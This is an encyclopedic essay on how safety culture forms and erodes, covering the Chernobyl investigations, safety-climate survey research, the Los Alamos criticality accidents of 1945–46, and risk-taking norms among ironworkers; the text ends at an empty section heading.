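# How safety culture develops and erodes in dangerous technical work, and how risk-taking becomes a mark of status

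## What safety culture means and how it is measured

Safety culture is the set of shared habits, beliefs and priorities that decide how a group treats danger when nobody is checking. The term comes from the nuclear industry and has spread to aviation, oil drilling, spaceflight, hospitals, university laboratories and companies that develop artificial intelligence. It has no agreed definition, and *What is safety culture*, by the British rail safety body RSSB, lists four, from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic". The term is meant to explain why one crew can work carefully while another, facing the same hazard under the same rulebook, cuts corners.

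Safety climate is what workers say, usually in a survey, about how much safety counts in their workplace at that time. *Multilevel model of safety climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) found real differences in climate between work groups inside a single organization, and traced them to the discretion supervisors have in applying formal procedures. For example, a rule may require a guard on a machine, but a supervisor with a late order decides whether the crew refits the guard before restarting, and the crew learns from that decision. The climate of the whole company affected how safely people behaved only through the climate of their own group, so once the group's score was known, the company-wide score added nothing to the prediction.

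### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

The phrase "safety culture" entered nuclear safety after the explosion at Chernobyl, a power station in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The crew of Unit 4 was testing whether a turbine cut off from its steam could supply electricity as it slowed down, until the diesel generators took over. The plan called for the reactor to produce 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, but power fell far too low during the preparations. The crew got it back up to only 200 megawatts, and to do that they had to pull out most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. They started the test anyway, and within a minute power surged and the reactor blew apart.

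That August, Soviet experts explained the accident in Vienna at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. The agency's expert advisory group, INSAG, then had a week to write up the accident. In its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), INSAG placed the root cause in the "human element" and called for a "nuclear safety culture" to supplement formal procedures, together with "the necessary disciplinary measures". Safety culture was therefore introduced mainly as a way to stop operators from breaking rules.

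This matched the official Soviet position. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the academician Valery Legasov held that only flagrant violations could have turned the reactor's design drawbacks into a disaster. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Reactor Badly Flawed, Experts Say* (1986) that Soviet officials acknowledged serious design flaws at the same meeting.

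INSAG first defined its own term, safety culture, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Roughly, it means the characteristics and attitudes of organizations and individuals that give nuclear safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". Including organizations matters because it extends the definition to designers, regulators and the boards that set budgets. INSAG also thought good practices were not enough if people applied them mechanically. The IAEA has since widened the definition beyond nuclear plants. Its 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers protection and safety in general.

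After two Soviet commissions re-examined the evidence, INSAG revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Several actions previously described as violations turned out not to have broken any rules.

| INSAG's position in 1986 | INSAG's position in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Safety procedures forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts | No such prohibition existed, though one should have |
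| Switching off the emergency core cooling broke procedures | The chief engineer could authorize it, and had done so |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines broke procedures | Procedures required the block at low power |
| The crew disabled the shutdown linked to the water level in the steam drums | They did not |
| The crew left too few control rods in the core | True, but the operator probably did not know the figure at the critical time |

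The operator did not know the reserve of control rods because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control console and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each reading. The computer also became unreliable during the test.

The rods had a worse problem, which the Soviet delegation had not mentioned in 1986. Each had a length of graphite below its absorbing section. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel, and because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, the reaction there could speed up before it slowed. INSAG therefore thought the emergency shutdown was probably the final trigger, but doubted that anyone would ever know for certain. Staff at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant with the same type of reactor, had found the fault in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and said that design changes would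 follow, but none did.

INSAG now gave more weight to the design, thin safety analysis and a weak regulator, but its members still thought critical actions by the crew were "most ill judged", above all the decision to rewrite the test on the spot when the reactor was plainly not in the state the plan assumed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, rejected even that criticism. In a reply that Nuclear Engineering International printed, he argued that the reactor could equally have exploded after a steam pipe burst, an accident the design should have withstood, and that only the designers were to blame for that.

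### Rules, norms and what peers respect

The emergency cooling system shows the difference between a rule and a norm. A rule is a written requirement enforced by managers or inspectors, while a norm is a standard that colleagues enforce on one another through respect, teasing or contempt. The rules let the crew switch the cooling off for the test, but the crew then ran the reactor at half power for about 11 hours with the cooling still off, which was not in the test plan. INSAG took those hours as a sign that safety culture was absent. In a crew with a strong norm, somebody would have been embarrassed by this and turned the system back on.

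INSAG's 1991 guidance lists questions for judging a plant, including whether staff follow procedures strictly when a quicker method exists and whether management and peer groups respect a good safety attitude. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) similarly notes that leaders can foster a climate "where working safely is esteemed". But in some trades, going without protection has been a status marker, a practice that earns a person respect from peers whatever its practical use. Workers then have to weigh written safety rules against their coworkers' respect.

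Three more terms recur in accounts of dangerous work, and the Chernobyl record has an example of each.

A **near miss** is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The discovery at Ignalina comes close to one, because staff saw shutdown rods add to the reaction they were meant to stop, and nobody died. People in the industry widely assumed that the dangerous combination of conditions would never occur. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept a departure from its own standard because nothing bad has followed. Near misses help only if people report them, so INSAG advised managers to treat errors chiefly as a source of experience and to avoid punishments that would teach staff to hide them.

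**Production pressure** is pressure from schedules, budgets and rivals to spend less time on safety. At Chernobyl, the dispatcher who managed the power supply delayed the test, which kept the reactor at half power for 11 hours. This helped create the conditions that later kept the crew from reaching the power level planned for the test. To counter such pressure, INSAG recommends basing bonuses on safety performance as well as output.

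**Stop authority** is the recognized right of a person to halt work over a safety concern. When the reactor's power would not return to 700 megawatts, the crew at Chernobyl had good reason to stop, but they changed the test instead. Recognition matters because a worker who has the right on paper may still not use it if doing so would mean losing the crew's respect or the boss's goodwill.

### How climate surveys work

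Safety culture is hard to measure directly because it consists largely of what people do when no one is watching. Researchers can measure safety climate more easily by asking employees about it, and they did so before the nuclear industry introduced the term "safety culture". In 1980 the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar wrote a 40-item questionnaire on how much safe conduct seemed to matter at work, and gave it to employees of 20 industrial companies in Israel. Workers in the same company tended to agree with one another, and companies with higher average scores tended to have safety programs that inspectors judged more effective. Workers' views of management's attitude to safety were among the most important answers.

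Most later surveys follow the same steps. Workers rate a series of statements about their managers or supervisors. Researchers check whether members of a group agree, since an average means little if half the crew trusts the supervisor and half does not. They then compare the group's average with behavior or accident records. Griffin and Curcuruto, in their review of the field, call climate in this sense a collective perception, so one worker's opinion is not enough to measure it.

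In Zohar's (2016) comparisons, questions written for a particular job predicted errors and safe behavior much better than generic ones. A scale for hospital nurses included a statement about having to give medications on time even in busy hours, and one about noticing a problem in someone else's patient. It predicted medication errors about twice as strongly as the generic scale (coefficients of −0.70 and −0.32). In another comparison, job-specific questions accounted for 21% of the variation in safe behavior, and generic questions accounted for 10%.

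Tailoring surveys makes their results hard to compare. Researchers have still not agreed on a common set of dimensions and items, according to *Safety Climate in High Safety Maturity Organisations*. Some surveys treat climate as a single dimension, and others split it into as many as 12. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, sensibly proposed treating a part of the survey as important only if it predicts actual safety performance.

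### What the surveys predict

The broadest early test was *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It separated what workers do, such as wearing protective gear or reporting hazards, from the accidents and injuries that follow, two outcomes that people often treat as one. In its model, climate and personality affect what workers know about safety and how much they care about it, which affects their behavior and, in turn, the number of injuries.

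The results partly fitted. Knowledge and motivation had the strongest links with safe behavior, and climate came close behind. For accidents and injuries, the group's shared climate, as measured by questionnaire, had the strongest link of any factor examined. This suggests that even a careful worker's risk depends a good deal on the crew.

An earlier meta-analysis, by Sharon Clarke in 2006, found a correlation of −0.33 between safety climate and injuries in studies that measured climate first and counted injuries afterwards. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation, and the negative figure here means that a better climate went with fewer injuries. Squaring it shows that the two share about 11% of their variation. A link of this size is useful to an organization with thousands of workers, but it is almost no help in predicting whether a particular crew will have an accident next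 month.

Many studies, however, measured climate after the injuries had happened, by asking about current climate and counting injuries from the past year. Clarke's correlation for those studies was −0.22. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, argued that such studies test whether injuries change climate, not whether climate prevents injuries. There is good reason to expect that injuries do change climate, because people who have watched a colleague get hurt revise their opinion of how much management cares.

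When Beus and colleagues pooled the studies again, this time separating individual opinions from shared ones, injuries predicted the shared climate better than the shared climate predicted injuries. A bad score may therefore predict future injuries or reflect past ones. Climate and injuries probably affect each other, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects.

They also found that management's commitment to safety, as workers perceive it, was the most robust predictor of injuries, which fits what Zohar found in 1980. The link was weaker when injuries were counted over a longer period. Some surveys also asked how dangerous the job is. That question does not belong, because firefighters will call their work dangerous under any management, and including questions like it made those surveys look better than they were.

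The injury counts are also unreliable. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. That would distort the comparison, since the workplaces where workers are most afraid may also record the fewest injuries.

Experiments can give better evidence of cause. In one 12-week trial, researchers asked seven to nine workers under each supervisor about the messages they had received in their latest conversation with that supervisor. One group of supervisors received the answers as feedback, and a control group did not. Climate scores, teamwork and independent safety audit results improved in the feedback group but did not change in the control group. Safe behavior changed in both groups, so the trial is weaker evidence that feedback affects behavior. It does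 show that changing how supervisors talk to workers can improve both climate scores and independent audit results within weeks.

Newer work has mostly built on these results. In *How is safety climate formed*, He et al. (2019) cite several meta-analyses, treat as settled that climate is a robust predictor of safety outcomes, and ask what produces it. "Robust" seems fair if it means that studies repeatedly find the link, but it should not suggest that the link is large or runs in only one direction.

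### Does "culture" explain anything?

The main objection to the concept of safety culture is that investigators tend to infer a bad culture from an accident and then use it to explain the accident. The sociologist Susan Silbey made a version of this argument in a 2009 review of writing on safety and culture. She also argued that explanations based on "culture" often focus on the attitudes of the workers with the least authority and leave out conflicts of interest and differences in power.

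The Chernobyl reports give this objection considerable support. In 1986 INSAG cited the disabling of the emergency cooling as a violation and concluded that plants need a safety culture. In 1992 it accepted that the chief engineer had authorized the disabling, but still counted the episode as evidence of poor safety culture. That INSAG kept its diagnosis after losing several of the main facts behind it begins to suggest that no fact could overturn it. The reports also fit Silbey's political point, since the first account blamed the people in the control room most heavily.

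Defenders have two replies. One is that the concept can apply beyond the control room. INSAG's 1991 definition covers organizations, and the IAEA report of 1992 finds safety culture lacking in design, engineering, manufacture and regulation "to no lesser extent" than in operation. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies the study of disasters to AI. They assume that operators generally act in good faith on the information they have, and look for causes in incentives, rushed schedules and organizations that do not want bad news. They also warn that many current AI safety methods shift responsibility onto front-line developers and users. They treat culture as one cause among several, and as a property of the whole organization.

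Survey evidence also answers the objection about hindsight. If researchers measure safety climate in January and compare the score with injuries from February to December, knowledge of those injuries can't have influenced the score. Some researchers also study high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents, so the evidence doesn't come only from investigating accidents.

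This second reply works well for falls, cuts and crushed fingers, which happen often enough to count. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, the events for which people most like to invoke culture. Reactor explosions are too rare to correlate with questionnaire results. A good record is no guide to the risk of catastrophe either. According to the IAEA report of 1986, Chernobyl's Unit 4 had been the most successful reactor of its type before the accident.

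A cultural explanation of a single disaster is informative only if it identifies a habit that colleagues could have seen beforehand and the people who had the power to change it. INSAG's closing reference to a "general lack of safety culture in nuclear matters" is too vague to meet this standard. Its account of the control rods does meet it, because engineers knew about the fault for three years and the chief designer could have acted.

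## Hand-run criticality experiments at Los Alamos, 1945–46

Physicists at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that built the first atomic bombs, tested how close a piece of plutonium or uranium was to a chain reaction by stacking or lowering other material around it by hand. This was dangerous, and their colleagues could see them doing it. Harry Daghlian died of radiation in September 1945 and Louis Slotin in May 1946, after accidents nine months apart with the same plutonium core. The surviving papers from the weeks after Slotin's death describe a rushed demonstration by an expert whom his colleagues trusted, a more ordinary event than the later story of a daredevil with a screwdriver.

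### Why closing a small gap could kill

When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small piece of metal, most neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. A critical mass is the amount at which each fission leads, on average, to one more, so the reaction sustains itself. That amount depends on what surrounds the metal. A neutron reflector, which the Los Alamos staff called a tamper, is a layer of material such as beryllium or tungsten carbide that sends escaping neutrons back in. A piece that is safe on a bare table can become critical inside a reflector. The human body also reflects neutrons, and *Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reports that Slotin's assembly was extremely sensitive to the position of the operator's hands.

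Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. While *k* is below 1, the assembly multiplies the neutrons from a small test source by roughly 1/(1 − *k*), or 10 times at *k* = 0.9 and 100 times at *k* = 0.99. A careful experimenter brings the assembly closer to critical in small steps, counts neutrons after each one, and plots the inverse of the multiplication. The line falls toward zero at the critical point, where *k* = 1, so the experimenter can estimate that point without reaching it.

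Just above *k* = 1 the reaction still grows slowly, because a few neutrons (about 0.2% of them in plutonium) come out late, some by many seconds. If *k* rises past 1 by more than that small fraction, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons and double in about a millionth of a second, too fast for anyone to pull a hand back. Malenfant noted in a later talk (*Criticality Safety*) that a microsecond is to a second roughly what a second is to ten days. According to Barbara Moon's 1961 magazine article, excerpted in Zwicker's *The Nuclear Death of a Nuclear Scientist*, the runaway reaction began with Slotin's equipment if two half-shells of beryllium came within an eighth of an inch of each other.

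### The dragon and Daghlian's death

Operators were better protected in the first of these experiments to go wrong than in the later ones. Otto Frisch, a physicist at the laboratory, proposed a machine that would briefly sustain a chain reaction on prompt neutrons alone. Richard Feynman, who sat on the committee that reviewed its safety, said it was like "tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon", and people called the machine the Dragon. It dropped a slug of enriched uranium down a piano-wire guide through a hollow stack of uranium hydride. The reaction ran for about a thousandth of a second before the slug fell out the other side. The operators pulled a cord from behind a wall of concrete blocks.

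Two bursts, which Malenfant dates to about July 1945, were larger than planned. The crew had taken the stack apart and reassembled it, which changed it slightly, and they could not predict exactly when the weak neutron source would set off the reaction. Some observers reported that the slug swelled with the heat and stuck in the stack. Nobody received more than about 25 rep, an old unit close to the rad, and Malenfant reports no long-term effects. Both Daghlian and Slotin had taken part in the Dragon experiments.

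Malenfant counts four accidents in this period: the two bursts and the accidents of Daghlian and Slotin. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Radiation Doses in the Pajarito Accident of May 21, 1946* (1948) includes one that Malenfant omits, on 4 June 1945, when water flowed into a tank around a uranium core and set off about ten times as many fissions as Slotin's accident.

The experiments also produced at least one near miss. The physicist Robert Wilson watched a colleague stack cubes of uranium hydride on a wooden table, with a single neutron counter as the only monitor, and noticed that the counter had lost its power supply. It lit up as soon as they got it working again. Wilson thought a few more cubes could have made the stack lethal. Furious, he complained to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but he had to leave the next day for the first atomic bomb test and let the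 matter drop. APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014) quotes Wilson's later regret: "I might have saved the lives of two people." He had complained to the right person, but pursuing the complaint depended on him alone.

On the night of 21 August 1945, Daghlian, who was 24, went back to finish an experiment from earlier in the day. He was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere when he dropped one onto the assembly. A security guard in the room was reading a newspaper with his back to the experiment and noticed only a bright flash on the page. Daghlian then took the stack apart by hand, which added heavily to his dose. He died 25 days later, and Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory thought he might have survived if he had moved away instead.

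The laboratory responded by forbidding anyone to run hazardous experiments alone. That dealt with the most obvious feature of the accident, but a partner could not have caught the brick or stopped the burst. In this kind of work, a second person helps mainly by objecting before the slip. To do that, they must watch, understand the method and feel able to interrupt, but the rule required only that they be present.

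According to Zeilig (2016), in *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"*, the staff also made two small spacers to keep the beryllium shells from closing completely. In October, Slotin helped rerun Daghlian's accident as an experiment. He had spent many hours at Daghlian's bedside and knew very well what a burst could do, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain his later actions.

### The afternoon of 21 May 1946

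The best account of Slotin's accident is by Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room. He wrote it for Darol Froman, the laboratory's deputy director, and it is dated 28 May 1946, when Slotin was still alive. Malenfant reprints it.

Schreiber had gone to the laboratory's outlying site in Pajarito Canyon with a colleague named Perlman to check plutonium cores and initiators, the small neutron sources that start a bomb's chain reaction, for the coming tests at Bikini Atoll. When they arrived at about 1:30 p.m., another measurement was still going, and part of it had to be repeated because someone had left out a shell. They waited about an hour to begin.

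Meanwhile Alvin Graves, who was going to do some of this work while Slotin was away, came in and asked Slotin to demonstrate a critical assembly. Nobody had planned one. Slotin first said he didn't have the right materials, then remembered the plutonium cores he had ordered down that morning and offered to do it "in about two minutes" once Schreiber and Perlman had finished counting. Schreiber replied that he would leave if Slotin was going to do it in two minutes, but would stay if it took half an hour. He told Froman that he had not meant this seriously, "since we all had confidence in Slotin's ability and judgment".

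At about 3:15 Schreiber put on rubber gloves and turned to an initiator at a bench about 15 feet away. He expected a slow approach to the critical point and meant to look up when the readings became interesting. Slotin stood at a low steel table with Graves just behind him. Three other staff members (Kline, Young and Cieslicki) and a security guard, Patrick Cleary, were around the table. Two or three minutes later, at most, Schreiber heard a noise or noticed a sudden movement, turned, and saw a blue flash around the beryllium as he felt a wave of heat. Slotin flipped the upper shell off. The flash had lasted no more than a few tenths of a second, and Slotin's left hand had been inside the glow.

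Other precautions had lapsed too. Everyone's radiation badge was in a lead box about 100 feet away, so none recorded the burst. A badge that was supposed to stay permanently under the table was missing. At Slotin's suggestion, Schreiber carried a handful of the badges back into the room and put them on the assembly. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory later judged this a great personal risk that yielded almost nothing, since the first flash had released all the neutrons.

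Eight people were in or around the room, so the rule against working alone did no good. Some of them had no part in the demonstration, and their presence served only to expose them to radiation. In a letter that appears in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*, the physicist Philip Morrison, Slotin's friend, estimated the average dose over Slotin's body at about 800 roentgens, give or take 200, after adjusting for the greater harm done by neutrons. He estimated that Graves received about 200 and nobody else more than about 100. Slotin died on 30 May.

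### Did the observers consent?

Schreiber ended his report by analyzing the causes. He denied that Slotin had been guilty of "criminal negligence" by any interpretation. The monitors were running, he wrote, and Slotin had provided wedges to keep the upper shell from dropping if it slipped. There were also enough observers "who, by their silence, agreed to the procedure". Schreiber opposed any attempt to assign legal blame, but thought that if anyone did assign it, everybody except Perlman and Cleary should share it equally, himself included, because the others had known enough to protest and had not.

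This was an honorable position, but his own narrative does not support it very well. Schreiber was busy with an initiator and looked up only at intervals. Graves had asked for the demonstration so that he could learn the procedure, which left him badly placed to stop it. Cleary did not even know what the sphere was, according to the statement quoted in *The blue flash*, by the historian Wellerstein (2016). In 1993 Schreiber wrote to Zeilig that several colleagues knew about the demonstrations but "were not aware of his unsafe method until it was too late". People cannot agree to a method they have not noticed, so their silence is better evidence that they trusted Slotin than that they approved of what he was doing, though Slotin would have had no way to tell which it was.

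Schreiber's joke about leaving was the closest thing to an objection on record, and it might have stopped the work if he had said it seriously. He had noticed that two minutes was too short, and in his analysis he listed as a cause that the assembly was put together too fast, without a dry run using inactive material.

Schreiber's 1993 letter added a technical criticism that the 1946 report lacks. Slotin lowered the upper shell toward the core, so any slip would close the gap. Schreiber thought he should have fixed the upper part in place and raised the lower part toward it, so that a slip would open the assembly harmlessly. "Louis knew this, of course," Schreiber wrote, adding that Slotin apparently thought he could get by with the simpler arrangement. The Dragon experiment had used gravity to end its reaction, but Slotin relied mainly on his grip to keep gravity from closing the gap.

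Schreiber doubted that new rules would help, because the people in the room had "nominally" complied with the old ones. His recommendations were mostly about who could stop the work. Several responsible people should see the plan for any new assembly well in advance, and any one of them could veto it. Observers should attend specifically to stop anything they considered hazardous, which would in effect give them stop authority. He also suggested rotating the work and moving anyone who "ceases to be nervous" about it to another job. Malenfant thinks these guidelines still form the basis of nuclear criticality safety.

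Malenfant's own judgment of the accident is harsher. He wrote his 1996 review in the style of a modern US Energy Department incident summary, as if Slotin were still in the hospital. He concludes that familiarity "apparently led to contempt for the hazards", citing a potentially dangerous experiment done on the spur of the moment, a cluttered room, people with no reason to be there, and the lack of any detailed plan or record. He also calls the laboratory's management negligent for not requiring effective controls after the earlier accidents. Yet in his recommendations he says that management cannot be held responsible for the safe operation of experiments, and that the final responsibility rests with the operators.

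The evidence of haste and poor preparation is strong, and Schreiber agreed with most of it. "Contempt" is a guess, made fifty years later, about Slotin's feelings. Schreiber's idea that people stop being nervous explains the same behavior without assuming that anyone despised the danger. But the rotation he proposed would remove people just as they became experienced, and Malenfant ranks operators' experience and diligence as the most important component of safety. Neither man solved this problem.

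Morrison's private letters suggest that the problem was not limited to Slotin. On 4 June he wrote to the physicist Bernard Feld that "the usual hasty and not-much planned experiment" had ended in "the usual slip of the hands". Morrison had worked on the Dragon and was grieving for a man he called "wholly sweet", so he had no obvious motive to make the work sound worse than it was. One bitter sentence is limited evidence of how the laboratory usually worked, but it fits Wilson's story of the dead neutron counter, which involved a different experimenter. Both suggest that haste was common in the group.

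### How much of the legend holds up

Most retellings include a warning from Enrico Fermi, the physicist who had built the first reactor. In The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016), Fermi tells Slotin that he will be "dead within a year" if he continues. APS News uses the same words, but as a warning about flouting safety protocols. Zeilig's article, probably the oldest of the three, is based on interviews and letters from 1989 to 1993. In it, Fermi tells Slotin that he will not last a year if he keeps "doing that experiment", but the article gives no source for this. Neither Schreiber's report nor Morrison's letters of June 1946 mention the warning.

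Fermi may well have said something like this, but in Zeilig's version the experiment is dangerous for anyone who keeps doing it, while in the APS version the danger comes from Slotin's disregard for the rules. Without a contemporary source, the remark should not count as evidence that Slotin ignored a personal reprimand.

Some of the tales of bravado probably started with Slotin. Moon wrote in 1961 that Slotin amused himself by planting false clues to a stylish past, and that many friends believed he had fought in the Spanish Civil War and flown with the Royal Air Force. Slotin's brother told Zeilig that he had only gone on a walking tour in Spain. K. Z. Morgan, who worked with Slotin at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, said that Slotin wanted the reactor there shut down so that he could adjust an experiment at the bottom of its water tank. His colleagues refused, and over the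 weekend, Morgan said, Slotin stripped to his shorts, dived in and made the adjustment. The account is somewhat more credible because Morgan is a named colleague and was appalled, but he had not seen the dive and told the story by telephone nearly fifty years later.

Time's *Nuclear Physics*, a review of a book about Oppenheimer and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, goes further. It describes Slotin as having an "apparent death wish" and throwing his body over the plutonium until everyone else could get out. The second claim contradicts Schreiber's account, in which Slotin removed the shell within a fraction of a second, before anyone had time to leave. Even the claim that he saved the others by removing the shell quickly is uncertain, since Morrison wrote on 3 June that the physicists were "not quite sure what stopped the reaction".

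The accounts also disagree about the screwdriver and the spacers.

| Account | Spacers or wedges | Screwdriver |
|---|---|---|
| Schreiber's report, 1946 | In place, but they failed | No mention |
| Cleary, as Burt Sauer retells it for the Los Alamos Historical Society | Fell out while Slotin was removing one | Slotin was prying the shells apart with it |
| Moon's article, 1961 | Slotin had removed two | Its blade held up one side of the upper shell |
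| APS News, 2014 | Slotin preferred to work without them | Its blade kept the shells apart |

Wellerstein, who worked from archive documents, also describes Slotin removing a spacer just before the slip. These accounts outweigh Schreiber's claim that a safety device was in place and failed, and he had not been watching closely. It is unclear whether the screwdriver was holding up the shell or only prying out a spacer. If it was holding up the shell, Slotin had knowingly made it the last barrier. If he was prying, the accident happened during setup, and he may not have begun the famous balancing act that day. APS News presents the screwdriver method as his regular practice, but Schreiber wrote in a 1993 letter that colleagues had not known about it.

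### What prestige did

Slotin had plenty of prestige. He had put together the core of the first atomic bomb, kept the army's receipt for it in his car, and was nicknamed "chief armorer of the United States". Few people could have checked his work. In a March 1946 letter he complained of being one of the few experienced "bomb putter-togetherers" left at Los Alamos.

Colleagues admired Slotin for taking risks. Bob Stewart, a former assistant, called him an inspiration because "he would always insist upon taking the greatest risk himself", though this praises him for sparing others, not for showing off. Wellerstein suggests, in what he calls speculation, that the demonstration was partly a "performance" before an audience, which may have made an error more likely. That would fit the theory that people take visible risks to signal skill. Wellerstein also quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow,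 who thought that production pressure caused more errors among underground workers than a macho culture did. Slotin had a busy afternoon and had promised to do the demonstration in two minutes, so similar pressure may explain his error as much as showmanship does.

The more damaging evidence is a letter that Robert Brode, a physics professor at Berkeley, wrote in September 1946 when asked to contribute to a memorial fund for Slotin. In the letter, which Zeilig prints, Brode said visitors had told him that the affair was "a scandal", and that the laboratory lacked automatic safeguards largely because Slotin had insisted they were unnecessary. This is secondhand, and Schreiber thought that no conventional automatic device he had seen at Los Alamos was fast enough to have helped, but Brode wrote within four months of the death. If Brode's account is accurate, Slotin's standing let him overrule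 protections that would have applied to everyone. Brode sent a small contribution but suggested that the money would do more good as a yearly award for outstanding work on safety, which would make caution a source of prestige too.

Prestige explains why nobody stopped Slotin better than it explains why he took the risk. Schreiber wrote within a week of the accident that everyone had confidence in Slotin, whereas much of the evidence that he was a daredevil comes from decades later or from stories he made up.

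### A quarter of a mile away

After the accident the deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until the laboratory could build a remote-control facility, which opened in Pajarito Canyon in 1947. Operators there worked roughly a quarter of a mile from the material. Schreiber had supported remote control but warned that it needed a fast, reliable way to stop the reaction. In the hand-run experiment, he wrote, "Slotin was that safety device", and without one a remote assembly might produce "a real explosion".

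The new arrangement was severely tested on 1 February 1951, as *A Study of an Accidental Radiation Burst* (Paine, 1951) describes. A crew wanted to know how close two pieces of enriched uranium could come under water before going critical. They had done much of what Schreiber asked for in 1946: they tested the safety devices with inactive copies, closed the gap in steps, and plotted the result after each one. They stopped with the pieces an inch apart, where the neutron multiplication was about 65, well under their limit of 150. From the curve, they estimated that the pieces would go critical at about 0.6 inches.

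Then they pressed the shutdown button, and the shutdown caused the burst. An air-powered lift was supposed to pull one piece up and away from the other. That piece hung 2.7 inches lower than its neighbor, so lifting it first brought their centers closer together, and the water also pushed it sideways toward the other piece. The most reactive part of the lifted piece was below its center of mass, which made the approach even closer. A neutron-absorbing cadmium sheet was supposed to drop between the pieces, but it fell too slowly. The dry run had shown that each device moved, but nobody had checked the exact path of the uranium. Paine concluded that the burst "could easily have been far more serious".

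| | Slotin, May 1946 | Remote-control burst, February 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Fissions | About 3 × 10¹⁵ | About 10¹⁷ |
| Nearest person | Hands on the assembly | About 1,200 feet away |
| Highest dose | About 800 roentgens (adjusted for neutrons) | 0.11 roentgens over two weeks, including the cleanup |
| Harm to people | One death, seven others exposed | None |

The 1951 burst was about 30 times larger, and a person standing beside the tank would have received a lethal 1,500 to 2,000 roentgens. The crew planned far better than Slotin had but still missed the fault. Their distance from the tank protected them, and it would have protected a careless crew just as well.

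Other bursts followed during remote experiments. In the foreword to McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues' *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), Hugh Paxton, a Los Alamos veteran, recalls that the person at the controls during the first of these exclaimed "a disaster!" but that none of them had any consequences. He contrasts them with a serious accident in a Los Alamos processing operation in December 1958, where the operators had no shielding or distance to protect them and depended on safe working practices.

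## Why people who want protection go without it: ironworkers and hockey players

High-steel ironworkers and professional hockey players can't do their jobs at a safe distance, so much of their protection is something they wear. For decades many in both groups didn't wear it, including some who feared injury or thought it foolish to go without. Bravado explains part of this, but a person who wants protection can also be worse off for using it when colleagues or rivals don't.

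### Hiding fear on the high steel

Ironworkers put up the steel frames of buildings and bridges, and for most of the trade's history they walked the beams with nothing to catch them. The sociologist Jack Haas, who did fieldwork among them, reported in 1977 that the workers were afraid but hid it from one another. They tested newcomers to see who stayed calm, and they used composure to judge whom to trust.

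The test was partly practical, because a worker who panics on a narrow beam while a crane lowers another beam can get a partner killed. In Fort Worth Weekly's *Iron Men* (2008), an ironworker named Smith recalls being stranded on the steel with two broken kneecaps and a partly severed finger. A colleague carried him 35 feet along an 8-inch beam, 180 feet up, to a crane that could bring him down. According to the article, ironworkers tell such stories as casually as other people mention a twisted ankle.

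Van Maanen and Barley (1982), in *Occupational Communities*, cite Haas's study as evidence that constant danger creates camaraderie and mutual regard. They also argue that behavior an employer considers deviant can be correct by the standards of the occupation. Possible examples from ironwork include riding a load of beams up on the crane's cable and walking the steel untied, which Folkstreams' *The Cultural Traditions of Ironworkers* lists among the practices that ironworkers remember.

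In 2001, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, tightened its steel-erection standard. Ironworkers resisted tying off, which means clipping a harness to an anchor, until the alternative was getting fired, according to Ironworkers Local 512's *Ironworker Safety* (2023). They said that nobody could tie off and stay productive, and that a lanyard could stop a worker from dodging a moving beam. The union doesn't mention prestige, but it probably wouldn't admit on its public website that members took risks to impress others.

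### Edgework

People may also value danger for the sense of control it gives them. The sociologist Stephen Lyng called this "edgework" in 1990. *Policing the edge* (Laurendeau and Van Brunschot, 2006) quotes his definition of it as "negotiating the boundary between chaos and order". Edgeworkers push their ability or equipment toward its limit while keeping enough control to get back. Gambling isn't edgework, because the gambler's skill has little effect on the result.

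Lyng saw edgework partly as an escape from bureaucratic life, in which people have little control. Mellor and Shilling argue that it has since become a respectable model for dealing creatively with uncertainty. If they are right, people may now get credit for edgework in ordinary careers as well as in their leisure time.

A group that admires control can also discourage recklessness, because it has a reason to look down on members who lose control. In the skydiving community that Laurendeau and Van Brunschot studied, the most pervasive restraint on risk-taking came from other jumpers.

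Edgework describes walking along a beam better than it describes playing hockey without a helmet. Walking the beam takes balance and nerve, and a worker might enjoy it with nobody watching, whereas playing without a helmet takes no more skill than playing with one.

### Schelling's helmet problem

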